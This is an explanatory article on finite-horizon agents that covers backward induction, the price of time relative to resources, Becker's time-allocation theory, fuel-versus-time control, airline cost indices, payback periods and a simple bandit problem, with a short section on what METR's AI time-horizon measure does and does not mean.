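# Finite-horizon agents: how a known lifetime changes the trade-off between time and resources

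## What it means for an agent to have a known lifetime

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of an objective: a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Theorists often assume that the agent acts forever, partly because an endless problem can have a simpler solution, with the same rule at every step. A finite-horizon problem has a last step. The agent's lifetime is the total number of steps or hours for which it can act, and its remaining time, T, is the part of that lifetime it has left. Its resources, W, are its stock of anything else it can use up, such as money, energy or computing power. The agent often has to decide how much time to give up to save resources, or how many resources to give up to save time.

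Suppose two agents must each sort a large archive. A slow method takes eight hours and costs 10 euros, while a fast one takes two hours and costs 100 euros. The agents are alike except that one has ten hours left and the other has a thousand. The slow method would use four-fifths of the first agent's remaining time, so it may be right to pay for speed, but the choice also depends on what the agent could do with the time and money. Saving six hours is worthwhile only if the agent has something good to do with them, and keeping the 90 euros is worthwhile only if it can still spend them or its objective counts what it leaves behind. The agent with a thousand hours would lose a smaller share of its time by choosing the slow method, but it also has more opportunities to use the money and more time to earn it back.

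The choice depends on the value of time, which is the largest amount of resources an agent should give up to gain one more hour. How large is that value, and how does it change with T and W? Does an agent invest, explore, gamble and cooperate differently as its end approaches, and when does the end make no difference? Do these results also apply to AI systems, many of which run for a single task and stop?

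### The parts of the problem

The basic model comes from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a mathematical account of an ideal agent. The agent and its environment take turns in numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the result is for the agent. A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. If the lifetime is m cycles, the best policy in cycle k is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards from cycle k to cycle m. Hutter keeps m finite at first because the sum may not converge as m grows without limit.

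The state is whatever the agent needs to know about the present situation to choose well, such as the position on a board, the money it has or the condition of a machine. Hutter uses the complete history as the state, which requires no assumption about how the environment works but means that no state occurs twice in the agent's life. Applied work usually uses a short summary of the history, chosen so that the state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state.

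An agent's objective can include more than the rewards it receives during its life. In lecture slides, Wu (2022) recommends the finite form for problems with "an intrinsic deadline" and adds a value for the final state to the rewards before the deadline. This terminal value is the value the agent's objective assigns to the resources and the state of the world left when its lifetime ends. If the terminal value is zero for every final state, money unspent at the last step is wasted. A parent who hopes to leave an inheritance has a terminal value that rises with W. Because terminal value is part of the objective, two agents with the same remaining time can have completely different terminal values.

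### Solving the problem from the end

Write r(s, a) for the reward from action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ is the next state, and R(s) for the terminal value of state s. Let V(T, s) be the highest expected total that an agent can reach from state s with T steps left. Then

V(0, s) = R(s)

V(T, s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(T − 1, s′) ], for T ≥ 1,

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the finite-horizon Bellman equation. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the best total still obtainable from wherever it leads, with one step fewer to go. Every reward counts in full however late it comes, and the last step arrives on schedule; discounting and uncertain lifetimes need a modified equation.

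Because V(0, s) is the terminal value, the agent can calculate V(1, s) from it, then V(2, s), and so on up to the present, a procedure called backward induction. In *Dynamic Programming*, Shimkin (2011) says the method became popular in the 1950s and 1960s mainly through the mathematician Richard Bellman, and that its underlying idea is to save computation.

For example, an agent in a small workshop earns 4 per hour with a basic tool and would earn 7 with a better one. Building the better tool takes one hour, during which the agent earns nothing. The terminal value is zero. The table applies the procedure to this case and gives the totals for an agent that still has the basic tool.

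| Hours left | Work this hour | Build this hour | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | work |
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 7 = 7 | work |
| 3 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 0 + 14 = 14 | build |

With one hour left, building a new tool leaves no time to use it. With two hours left, building leaves one hour at 7, which is less than the 8 earned by working both hours at 4. With three hours left, building leaves two hours at 7, for a total of 14, while working now and then following the best policy for the remaining two hours earns 12. The tool, the options and the earnings are the same in all three rows. Only T differs, and it changes the best action, so a rule that considers the tool but ignores T would choose wrongly in some of these cases.

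If the better tool outlasts the agent, and the agent's objective includes a value of 3 for leaving it behind, then with two hours left building yields 7 + 3 = 10 and working yields 8, so the agent builds. If the tool's terminal value is 5, the agent builds even in its last hour, giving up 4 in earnings for a tool it will never use. Predicting this agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing the tool's terminal value as well as the agent's remaining time.

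The probabilities in the equation represent chance, which makes the difference between a policy and a fixed plan clearer. The textbook chapter *Finite horizon model* uses the example of a chess match of two games, followed by sudden death if the score is level. In each game a player chooses timid or bold play. Suppose timid play draws with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses, while bold play wins with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses. Only bold play can win in sudden death, so a level score after two games has a terminal value of 0.45, a lead has a value of 1 and a deficit has a value of 0.

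With one game left, a player who is ahead does best to play timidly, which wins the match with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945. A player who is behind has to play boldly, which wins it with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. One game earlier, at the start of the match, bold play gives 0.45 × 0.945 + 0.55 × 0.2025, or about 0.54, and timid play gives less. The player therefore wins the match more often than not, although neither style wins even half of the single games. If the player chose a style for each game before the match and kept to it regardless of the score, the chance of winning would be at most 0.43, so the difference comes from reacting to the first result.

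The computation saved by backward induction grows quickly with the length of the agent's life. In 10 hours, the workshop agent could follow 1,024 different sequences of working and building. In 1,000 hours, the number of possible sequences has 302 digits, but backward induction needs only about 2,000 comparisons, one for each tool and each hour. In more complex problems, the number of states becomes the obstacle, because the agent must repeat the comparison for every state it might reach.

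The equation also shows that the remaining time doesn't matter when the present action has no effect on the next state. The second term in the brackets is then the same for every action, so the agent can choose by immediate reward alone. Hutter gives the example of an agent that guesses the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones and earns 1 for each correct guess. The agent's guesses don't affect the sequence, so the best guess is the more probable digit, however many guesses remain.

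In another of Hutter's examples, an agent can earn a holiday of l days by working √l days in a row, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 12 days, the best schedule is 3 days of work and 9 of holiday. With 110 days, it is 10 of work and 100 of holiday. After three days the two agents have identical histories, but the shorter-lived agent starts its holiday while the other keeps working. An agent with an infinite lifetime would have reason to postpone its holiday forever.

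### Four meanings of "horizon"

In the workshop with zero terminal value, T is how long the agent will exist, how far into the future outcomes count for its objective, and how many steps ahead it calculates. The technical literature often does not distinguish between these quantities. Hutter, for instance, uses m for the lifetime in one place and for the horizon in another. This is harmless when the three quantities are equal, but in many real cases they differ.

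An agent's lifetime is the period in which it can act. From here on, "horizon" used alone means the point beyond which outcomes no longer count in the agent's objective. A woman of eighty who plants an oak for her great-grandchildren has a horizon far beyond her lifetime. A temporary worker whose only aim in the job is to finish the accounts by Friday has a horizon of a few days for that aim, though she can expect to live for decades. The Bellman equation can represent both people. For the woman who plants the oak, T is reached when she dies, and the terminal value R covers what comes later. For the worker, rewards in the accounting problem stop on Friday, however long she lives.

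An agent's planning depth, which is how far ahead it calculates, is separate from its lifetime. A chess program may examine a dozen moves ahead in a game that will last eighty, and use rough estimates for the value of positions beyond that, while still aiming to win the game. If it gives up a strong position for a quick gain, the cause may be a poor estimate, so the choice doesn't show that its objective excludes the end of the game. Shallow calculation can even be optimal, as in the guessing problem, where the agent needs to plan only one step ahead.

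Finally, "horizon" can describe a task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on language-model agents, AI programs that use a text-generating model to carry out a series of actions. It defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to get from the starting state to completion, which depends on the task and its environment rather than on the system attempting it. A task's length therefore doesn't determine the worker's lifetime. Masons who each worked for thirty years built cathedrals that took a century, and a clerk with a long career may never handle a task longer than ten minutes. The survey also distinguishes task length from the amount of text a model can take in at once and from memory that persists between sessions. A program whose model can take in only a little text at once can still complete a long task if the software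 around it keeps summarising the earlier steps.

### What the "time horizon" of an AI model measures

The most widely quoted horizon in discussions of AI measures task length. METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for many models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in working time for a human expert, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It then runs each model on the tasks, fits a curve for the probability of success against human working time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

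In a post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour the model can replace. "Serial" excludes work that many people could share, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR explicitly rejects the reading that a model with an eight-hour time horizon runs for eight hours, and adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An operator could shut down such a model after ten minutes or keep a much weaker one running for a year. The procedure does not measure how long a model will go on existing, or whether its objective, if it has one, extends beyond the task.

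Human working time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for them hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily elsewhere. It is thus much easier for a model to progress from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, human completion time is still the yardstick, and readers often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex.

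## How much an hour is worth in resources

In the archive example, the fast method costs 90 euros more than the slow one and saves six hours, so choosing it buys time at 15 euros an hour. This is a good purchase if an hour is worth more than that to the agent. The agent's price of time is how much an hour is worth to it in resources. This price follows from the value function V.

Suppose that the stock W is the only part of the agent's state that matters, so that the value function becomes V(T, W). Write V_T for the marginal value of remaining time, which is the rate at which V rises as the agent gains time, and V_W for the marginal value of resources. Now offer the agent a short extra time h for p · h units of its stock. Accepting adds V_T · h to its total and takes away V_W · p · h. The two amounts cancel when

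p = V_T / V_W.

This ratio is the price of time. The agent should accept any offer of extra time that costs less per hour than this price and refuse any that costs more. Dividing value per hour by value per euro gives a price in euros per hour, and doubling every reward in the agent's objective does not change it.

The ratio is exact only for small amounts of time. For a whole hour out of ten, the agent should compare the totals before and after, and the answer may differ from the ratio by several per cent. The ratio also works only if V_W is above zero. If an agent has more money than it could spend before its end and places no terminal value on the remainder, it loses nothing by giving up the surplus, so it should trade all of it for even a minute.

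Whether an hour is worth more resources to a short-lived agent than to a long-lived one depends on what the agent can do with its hours and its stock. Simple formulas for V show how much the answer varies.

### A fixed stock that is useless after the end

Take an agent that cannot add to its stock and whose terminal value is zero. If it spends c units in an hour, that hour produces a value of c^a, where a is a number between 0 and 1. Returns diminish: with a = 1/2, spending 4 units produces 2 and spending 100 units produces 10. The agent therefore does best to spend evenly, because a unit moved from an hour of high spending to an hour of low spending adds more than it takes away. Each hour gets W/T, and the total is

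V(T, W) = T · (W/T)^a = T^(1 − a) · W^a.

From this, V_T = (1 − a) · (W/T)^a and V_W = a · (W/T)^(a − 1), so the price of time is

p = ((1 − a)/a) · (W/T).

For a given stock of resources, halving the remaining time doubles the amount of resources an hour is worth. An agent with little time has to use its stock within a few hours. The last units it uses in each hour add little, so it loses little by giving some of them up for an extra hour, which lets it spread the rest over more time.

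The factor (1 − a)/a depends on how quickly returns diminish. At a = 1/2 it equals 1, so an hour is worth the stock divided by the number of hours remaining. At a = 0.9 it is only 1/9, because an agent with nearly constant returns can use a large stock in a few hours with little waste and has little reason to give up resources for more time.

Suppose an agent with a = 1/2 and W = 1,000 must first complete a task. The slow method takes two hours and uses no resources, while the fast method takes one hour and uses 20 units. The agent then uses its remaining stock evenly over its remaining hours, which produces a total equal to the square root of the product of those hours and that stock.

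| Remaining time and method | Hours left afterwards | Stock left | Spending per hour | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10, slow | 8 | 1,000 | 125 | √8,000 ≈ 89.4 |
| T = 10, fast | 9 | 980 | 108.9 | √8,820 ≈ 93.9 |
| T = 1,000, slow | 998 | 1,000 | 1.002 | √998,000 ≈ 999.0 |
| T = 1,000, fast | 999 | 980 | 0.981 | √979,020 ≈ 989.5 |

The fast method gives the short-lived agent 5% more and the long-lived agent about 1% less. It uses 2% of each agent's stock, but it increases the time left after the task by an eighth for the short-lived agent and by only about a thousandth for the long-lived one.

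The fast method is better when 980 · (T − 1) is greater than 1,000 · (T − 2), which is when T is below 51. At 51 hours the two methods tie. The formula for small amounts of time, W/T, puts the boundary in almost the same place, since it reaches 20 at T = 50. It is less accurate near the end. At T = 10 it gives an hour a value of 100, but the agent should give up at most about 91 for one whole extra hour.

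The same calculation for any stock W shows that the fast method is better when W is greater than 20 · (T − 1). An agent with 10 hours and only 100 units should therefore choose the slow method, and an agent with 1,000 hours and 100,000 units should choose the fast one. In this model, the value of an hour depends on the stock per remaining hour, so a shorter life makes each hour worth more resources only if the stock has not shrunk in proportion.

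If stock and lifetime shrink in proportion, W/T stays the same, and so does what an hour is worth. This happens to every agent in this model that follows its own best plan. An agent that starts with 1,000 hours and 1,000 units uses one unit an hour, so it reaches its last ten hours with ten units, and an hour is still worth one unit to it. An hour becomes worth more to an agent that has hoarded its stock, received a late windfall or learned that it has less time than it thought. If the agent with 1,000 units found out at the start that it had 10 hours instead of 1,000, an hour would go from being worth 1 unit to being worth 100.

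### When the agent can sell its time

People can usually exchange time for money by working. Becker (1965) built a general theory on this fact in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*. In his model, a household combines goods and time to produce what it actually wants. Seeing a play, for instance, takes a ticket and an evening, so its full cost is the price of the ticket plus the value of the evening in some other use. Becker combined the household's limits on money and hours into a single limit, because a household that wants more goods can work longer and spend less time on consumption.

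With a wage of w per hour, other resources W and total time T, the merged limit is

money spent on goods + w · (time spent on consumption) = W + wT.

Becker called the right-hand side full income. The best total the household can reach depends on W and T only through this sum. One more hour adds w to the sum and one more unit of money adds 1, so the price of time is w. This price does not depend on the lifetime or the household's tastes. *The Value of Time*, which deals with the demand for air travel, notes that a household helps to determine its money budget by choosing how much to work but cannot change the total amount of time.

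The wage sets the value of an hour only for an agent that sells some of its hours and could sell more or fewer. Suppose both agents in the fast-or-slow example can work for 30 units an hour. The agent with 10 hours and 1,000 units should refuse, because an hour is already worth about 100 units to it. The agent with 1,000 hours should work for about 483 of them, which leaves it with 15,500 units to spend over 517 hours, or 30 an hour. An hour is now worth 30 units to it instead of 1, so it too should spend 20 units to save an hour. The option to work keeps the value of an hour from falling below the wage, which here is high enough for both agents to choose the fast method.

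Pay must also arrive early enough to be useful. An agent that places no value on resources left at the end of its life gains nothing from wages it receives in its last minute, however high they are.

Becker's result also assumes that work is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. According to *Transport and time use*, leaving work out of the household's objective was pivotal to his conclusion that time is worth the wage. In 1966, Johnson added time at work to the objective. The value of an hour then equals the wage plus the money value of how pleasant or unpleasant an hour of work is. If someone earns 30 an hour and enjoys the last hour of work as much as a gift of 5, an hour is worth 35 to them, but if they dislike it to the same degree, an hour is worth 25.

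DeSerpa extended the theory in 1971 with a model that *Behind the Subjective Value of Travel Time Savings* (Jara-Díaz and Guevara, 2003) sets out and applies. A person with limited money and time chooses goods and how many hours to spend on each activity. Some activities, such as travelling to work, also have a minimum duration. Each limit has a multiplier, the amount by which the best attainable total would rise if the limit were one unit looser. DeSerpa called the ratio μ/λ the value of time as a resource, where μ is the multiplier for time and λ the multiplier for money. This is the same ratio as V_T/V_W, except that the period in his model is a day or a week and here it is a lifetime.

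DeSerpa distinguished this general value from the value of saving time in a particular activity, which is μ/λ minus the money value of experiencing the activity's last hour. Saving an hour of an unpleasant commute is therefore worth more than an hour in general. If a person freely spends more than the minimum time on an activity, saving time in it is worth nothing. For example, a diner who lingers at the table would not pay for quicker service. For an agent that sorts archives, the general value of time measures the value of saving an hour of sorting only if the agent's objective is indifferent to time spent sorting.

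Jara-Díaz and Guevara also worked out the case in which a person's objective is a product of powers of time and goods, similar to T^(1 − a) · W^a. Leaving aside the exact constant, their value of time is

(money left for goods after paying for travel) / (hours left after work and travel).

This has the same form as the value of an hour to an agent with a fixed stock, with money for goods in place of W and free time in place of T. Becker described the historical effect in his *Nobel Lecture*: economic progress has multiplied goods (raising W) while a day still has 24 hours (leaving T unchanged), and "time becomes more valuable as goods become more abundant".

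Jara-Díaz and Guevara used data on 366 workers from a 1991 survey in Santiago, Chile. The higher-income group earned an average of 50.4 pesos a minute, and the lower-income group earned 22.8. The higher earners took an average of 0.32 hours to get to work and 65% of them drove, compared with 0.45 hours and 35% for the lower earners. This fits the idea that people with more money per hour buy more speed, but much of the difference came from who had a car to drive. Among workers with a licence and a car at home, 73% of the higher earners and 68% of the lower earners drove. The averages also don't separate speed from distance, so they can't give a price of time by themselves. The full model's estimates depend on the assumption that the workers had settled into jobs with satisfactory pay and hours, which Jara-Díaz and Guevara had no information to check.

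### Resources that keep their value or grow

The fixed-stock agent pays for speed because its resources will soon be useless. If they keep their value after the end, that reason disappears. Suppose each hour of the agent's life yields a constant return r, spending doesn't raise this return, and each unit left at the end counts for a constant v. Then

V(T, W) = rT + vW,

and the price of time is r/v. Take a guard whose every hour on duty has a value of 12 and who leaves any unspent money to a successor, with a value of 1 per unit. An extra hour is worth 12 units to this guard with ten hours left, and 12 units with a thousand hours left. Offered an hour for 20 units, the guard should refuse in both situations.

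Investment gives a price that depends on the stock but still not on the remaining time. Suppose an agent reinvests everything at a growth rate of g per hour, and its objective counts only its final wealth. Then

V(T, W) = W · e^(gT),

so V_T = gV, V_W = V/W and the price of time is gW. An hour is worth one hour's growth. With 1,000 units and a growth rate of 1%, that is 10 units, and the agent should use the slow method of the earlier example whether it has 10 hours left or 1,000. If growth is faster than about 2% an hour, it should use the fast method in both cases. The comparison assumes that the task interrupts the investment, as it would if the agent had to look after the investment in person. If the money grew just as well during the task, finishing an hour sooner would add nothing to final wealth.

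The value of an hour, gW, can still rise over the agent's life because W rises. After 100 hours of growth at 1% an hour, a stock of 1,000 units has become about 2,718, and an hour is worth about 27 units. This increase comes from the larger stock, not from the nearness of the agent's end, since another agent with the same 2,718 units and a thousand hours left would give up just as much to save an hour. The result also holds if each additional unit of final wealth matters less than the one before, because the method that leaves more wealth at the end is still better.

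### One task and a deadline

Suppose an agent has only one task, which takes eight hours by a slow method and six by a fast one, and is worthless if unfinished when the agent's lifetime ends. With ten hours left, the agent can finish by either method, so it should spend nothing extra on the fast one. With seven hours left, it can finish only by the fast method, and should be willing to spend up to the full value of the task on it. With four hours left, it can't finish by either method, so it should again spend nothing on speed. As the agent's remaining time shrinks, the most it should spend on speed rises from nothing to the full value of the task, then falls back to nothing.

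Here V jumps when time runs out. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as vehicles and machines, has a smoother version of the same problem. A craft must travel a fixed distance, starting and ending at rest, and its engine can push forwards or backwards up to some maximum force. The pilot can minimise either travel time or fuel use.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a minimum-time problem needs a limit on the engine's force, because otherwise a stronger push could always bring the travel time closer to zero. With that limit, the best plan is to accelerate fully for half the trip and brake fully for the other half. Engineers call this bang-bang control. If the plan must also save fuel, the best choice is a shorter burn, a period of coasting and then a burn to brake, which they call bang-off-bang. *Hidden States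 as Value Gradients* (2026) contrasts both with control that minimises the square of the force, where the force varies smoothly instead of switching.

Minimizing fuel is a well-defined goal only when the available time is specified, because a slower trip always needs less fuel and the trip that used the least would take forever. The standard remedy, which Ruderman (2025) describes in *Design and Application of Energy-saving Sub-Optimal Sliding Mode Control*, is to require arrival within a fixed multiple of the minimum time.

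A worked example gives the exchange rate. Let the distance be 100 and the maximum acceleration 1, in matching units, and measure fuel by the force of the engine multiplied by how long it runs. To reach a cruising speed of v, the craft burns v units of fuel, and it burns v more to stop. In a trip of length T it covers v · (T − v). Setting this equal to 100 and solving for v gives the total fuel:

F(T) = T − √(T² − 400).

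The fuel saved by allowing slightly more time is the slope of this curve with its sign reversed, T/√(T² − 400) − 1.

| Time allowed | Fuel used | Fuel saved per unit of further time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the minimum) | 20 | no upper limit |
| 20.5 | 16 | 3.56 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 52 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 101 | 2 | 0.02 |

The first half-unit of time beyond the minimum saves 4 units of fuel, a fifth of the total. Lengthening the trip from 52 to 101 units of time saves only 2. If the agent's objective includes leftover fuel, extra time is extremely valuable near the minimum trip time and becomes almost worthless as the trip gets much longer. If the objective doesn't include leftover fuel and the tank holds enough for the fastest trip, extra time has no value.

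An engineer can decide how much fuel a unit of time is worth and let the arrival time follow from that, instead of fixing the time allowed. In *Characterization of Minimum Time-Fuel Optimal Control for LTI Systems*, Sarkar, Patil and Kar (2021) minimise the total of k + |u(t)| from departure to arrival, where |u(t)| is the rate of fuel use and k is a constant amount added for each unit of time. A larger k brings an earlier arrival and uses more fuel. At the best arrival time, making the trip slightly longer would save exactly k units of fuel per extra unit of time, so k is what a unit of time is worth in fuel. In the worked example, when k is two-thirds, the best trip lasts 25 units of time.

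The solution also determines when the engine should run. At each moment, the switching function measures how much a unit of thrust would reduce the quantity being minimized over the rest of the trip. The engine runs at full force when this reduction is greater than the one unit of fuel that the thrust uses, and it stays off when the reduction is smaller. In the middle of the trip the reduction is smaller, so the craft coasts.

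Spacecraft designers face the same choice, since fuel takes up mass that could be payload and a longer flight raises the cost and risk of the mission. *Learning Optimal Control and Dynamical Structure of Global Trajectory Search Problems* (2024) uses a weight, ω, that runs from 0 for minimum time to 1 for minimum fuel. At 0 the engine runs at full thrust for the whole flight, and at 1 it alternates between full thrust and none. For any weight in between, saving one unit of time is worth (1 − ω)/ω units of fuel.

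### The price airlines put on a minute

Control theory calculates the best trip for a given price of time, but the price itself has to come from somewhere else. Airlines derive it from their accounts. Airbus' *Getting to Grips with the Cost Index* (1998), a guide for airlines, writes the cost of a flight as

(price of fuel) · (fuel burned) + (cost per minute) · (flight time) + fixed costs.

Dividing the speed-dependent part of the cost by the price of fuel gives fuel burned plus the cost index multiplied by flight time. The cost index is therefore the cost of time divided by the cost of fuel, in kilograms of fuel per minute, and it has the same role as k. The crew enter it into the flight management computer, which calculates the speeds for climb, cruise and descent. An index of zero gives the lowest fuel use and the longest range, while the maximum index gives the highest permitted speed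 regardless of fuel cost.

For the A319 and A321, the guide's typical values range from 25, for an airline with expensive fuel and low time costs, to 80, for one with cheap fuel and high time costs. At the table's middle value of 45, it is worth burning up to 45 kilograms of extra fuel to arrive one minute earlier, or 2,700 kilograms per hour saved.

Boeing uses different units. Its index is the time cost in dollars per hour divided by the fuel price in cents per pound, so an index of 12 means an hour is worth 1,200 pounds of fuel (Roberson 2007, *Fuel Conservation Strategies*). Jeppesen's *Your Aircraft Are Not Flying at Maximum Fuel Efficiency* warns that the same number means different things on Boeing and Airbus aircraft. An Airbus index of 45 corresponds to about 60 in Boeing's units.

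A large error in the price of an hour is expensive. Roberson reports a study of one airline whose 737-700s flew at an index of 45 when the best value was 12. The airline was in effect burning up to 4,500 pounds of fuel to save an hour worth 1,200 pounds. Correcting the index would have added three minutes to a typical 1,000-mile trip and saved $1.8 to $2.0 million a year. Small errors do much less harm, because total cost changes slowly near its minimum. According to the Airbus guide, an error of $5 a minute in the cost of time can raise the cost of a trip by 0.2% to almost 2%, depending on the aircraft and where the index lies.

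The cost of time in this calculation is the cost of one more minute, and the average hourly cost can be a poor guide to it. A crew on a fixed salary may cost no more on a longer flight, although shorter flights sometimes allow a smaller crew or shorter rest periods. The calculation includes maintenance that falls due after a number of flying hours, but not maintenance that depends on the number of take-offs. Connecting flights bring back the deadline problem, because a few extra minutes may cost nothing until passengers start to miss them.

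The remaining life of the aircraft doesn't appear in the formula. An airline can hire crews, lease aircraft and buy fuel at market prices, so the market sets its price of time, much as it does for Becker's household. An aircraft a month from scrapping should fly at the same index as a new one of the same type if an extra minute costs the same for both.

The price of the resource matters as much as the value of time. US airlines paid $4.11 a gallon for jet fuel in April 2026, up from $2.31 a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soaring jet fuel costs slam airlines, sending airfares higher and profits lower* (2026). If an airline's time costs had not changed, an index of 45 should have fallen to about 25. In October, the price of fuel was still nearly double its February level, according to Hong's *Airlines are trading nearly 23% higher ticket prices for emptier planes* (2026).

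Aircraft IT's *When Every Fuel Drop Counts* (2026), an article that also promotes flight-planning software, recommends cutting the index to zero. It estimates that a typical low-cost airline that had used an index of 10 would save around 1% of its fuel, while adding a few minutes to short flights and around a dozen to long ones. But if the fuel price doubles, that is a reason only to halve the index. An index of zero is right only if an extra minute costs the airline nothing, though it could also make sense in a physical shortage, when the airline cannot buy the fuel it needs at the quoted price and each kilogram is worth more than it costs.

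### When short-lived agents pay more for speed

The claim that short-lived agents pay more for speed compares agents with the same stock and different remaining times. It is true when the price of time falls as T grows, which requires

V_TT / V_T < V_WT / V_W,

where V_TT and V_WT are the rates at which V_T and V_W change as the agent gains time. For the agent with a fixed stock, a = 1/2 and ten hours left, one more hour lowers the marginal value of time by about 5% and raises the marginal value of resources by about 5%, so the price falls by roughly 10%. With reinvestment, both marginal values grow at the same rate, and the price stays where it was.

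| Situation | V(T, W) | Price of an hour | With less time and the same stock, the agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock, useless after the end | T^(1 − a) · W^a | ((1 − a)/a) · (W/T) | more |
| Sells time at a wage w | a function of W + wT | w | the same |
| Constant return per hour, leftovers keep their value | rT + vW | r/v | the same |
| Reinvests everything, only final wealth counts | W · e^(gT) | gW | the same |
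| One task with a deadline | jumps when there is enough time to finish | nothing with time to spare, a great deal without | more, the same or less |

The claim therefore holds for an agent whose resources will soon be useless, whose returns from spending diminish, and which cannot sell its time for more than it is already worth. The agent must also have a large stock of resources for the time it has left. If its stock has shrunk in proportion to its remaining time, it gives up the same amount for an hour as before, and if its stock has shrunk further, it gives up less. The formulas also leave out chance, which matters when a small stock makes gambling worthwhile.

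The claim is false for an agent that can trade time at a fixed wage, or whose resources keep their value or grow after it stops. It is also false for most of the life of an agent that has a single task and plenty of time to finish it.

The relationship reverses when each additional hour is more productive than the last, as happens if the agent can spend time improving its later output. Suppose the agent's first hour yields r, its second 2r, its third 3r and so on, while leftover resources keep a constant value v. With many hours, V is approximately rT²/2 + vW, and an extra hour is worth about rT/v units of resources. If r = 0.1 and v = 1, that is 100 units for an agent with 1,000 hours left and 1 unit for an agent with 10. The hour is worth more to the long-lived agent because it comes after a longer period of improvement. If offered an hour for 20 units, the long-lived agent should accept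 and the short-lived agent should refuse, the opposite of what they should do with a fixed stock of 1,000.

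## Investing, exploring and waiting

An agent often has to give up output now to produce more later. It may stop work to learn a skill, try a supplier it knows little about, refuse a fair offer in the hope of a good one, or postpone a job until better equipment is on sale. In each case it loses output immediately and benefits over the steps that follow, so the benefit depends on how many steps it has left. In the examples below, the terminal value is zero unless stated otherwise.

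### The payback condition

Suppose an agent produces r units per step, and can stop producing for k steps in order to produce r′ units per step afterwards. With T steps left, it gets rT if it carries on as before and r′ · (T − k) if it invests. Investing gives more when

T > k · r′ / (r′ − r).

The right-hand side is the payback time. Investing increases an agent's total output only if the agent has more time left than this. If the investment takes 10 steps and raises output from 1 to 1.25 units per step, the payback time is 10 · 1.25 / 0.25 = 50 steps. The agent loses 10 units while it invests and then gains an extra 0.25 units per step, so it needs 40 more steps to recover them. With 49 steps left, it would produce 48.75 units by investing and 49 without investing. With 1,000 steps left, it would produce 1,237.5 units by investing and 1,000 without investing.

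An investment that takes k steps to finish pays back after 2k steps if it doubles output, 11k steps if it adds 10%, and 101k steps if it adds 1%. Even an enormous improvement needs more than k steps to pay back, because the agent has to finish the investment before it can use it. A short-lived agent can still have good reason to invest if the investment is quick. With 100 steps left, an agent should spend one step on a 2% improvement, which pays back after 51 steps, but not ten steps on a 10% improvement, which pays back after 110.

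A terminal value shortens the payback time. If the agent's objective assigns a value of R to the improvement it leaves behind, the condition becomes T > (k · r′ − R) / (r′ − r), provided the agent has time to finish. In the example with a payback time of 50 steps, an R of 5 reduces that time to 30. Some investments use up resources instead of time. The agent gains from them if the extra output over the remaining T steps is worth more than whatever else it could have done with those resources. Acquiring money, tools or influence over others can be an investment in this sense.

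A long-lived agent can also invest repeatedly. Suppose each ten-step investment raises its output by 0.25 units per step. After n investments, the agent produces 1 + 0.25n units in each of its remaining T − 10n steps, and its total output is highest when n is about T/20 − 2.

| Steps left at the start | Steps spent investing | Output per step afterwards | Total output | Total without investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
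| 50 | 0 or 10 | 1 or 1.25 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.75 | 122.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 480 | 13 | 6,760 | 1,000 |

The agent eventually stops investing because each new investment takes longer to make up for the output lost while making it. The first investment needs 50 remaining steps, the second 60 and the third 70, because an agent that already produces more gives up more output each time it invests. An agent with 100 steps and an agent with 1,000 both invest for the first 30 steps. The short-lived agent then starts producing, while the long-lived one keeps investing for another 450 steps before it produces anything.

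### Trying an unknown option

Some investments yield information. Suppose an agent chooses between two methods at each step and receives a reward of 1 if the chosen method succeeds and 0 if it fails. The known method succeeds 60% of the time. The agent has never used the new method and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

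With a uniform prior, the new method's chance of success on the first try is 1/2. After s successes in n tries, the chance on the next try is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so one success raises it to 2/3 and one failure lowers it to 1/3.

Trying the new method lowers the agent's expected reward on that try by 0.1, because the new method has a 50% chance of success and the known method has a 60% chance. If the try fails, the agent goes back to the known method, so it benefits from what it learns only if the first try succeeds.

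With three tries left, a success on the first leaves two more. The agent should use the new method again, and keep it for the last try if it succeeds or return to the known method if it fails. These two tries are worth

2/3 + (2/3) · (3/4) + (1/3) · 0.6 = 1.367,

compared with 1.2 for two tries of the known method. The gain is 0.167, and since it comes only half the time, it is worth 0.083 in advance. This is less than the cost of 0.1, so the agent should stay with the known method. Its expected total is 1.80, against 1.783 if it starts with the new one.

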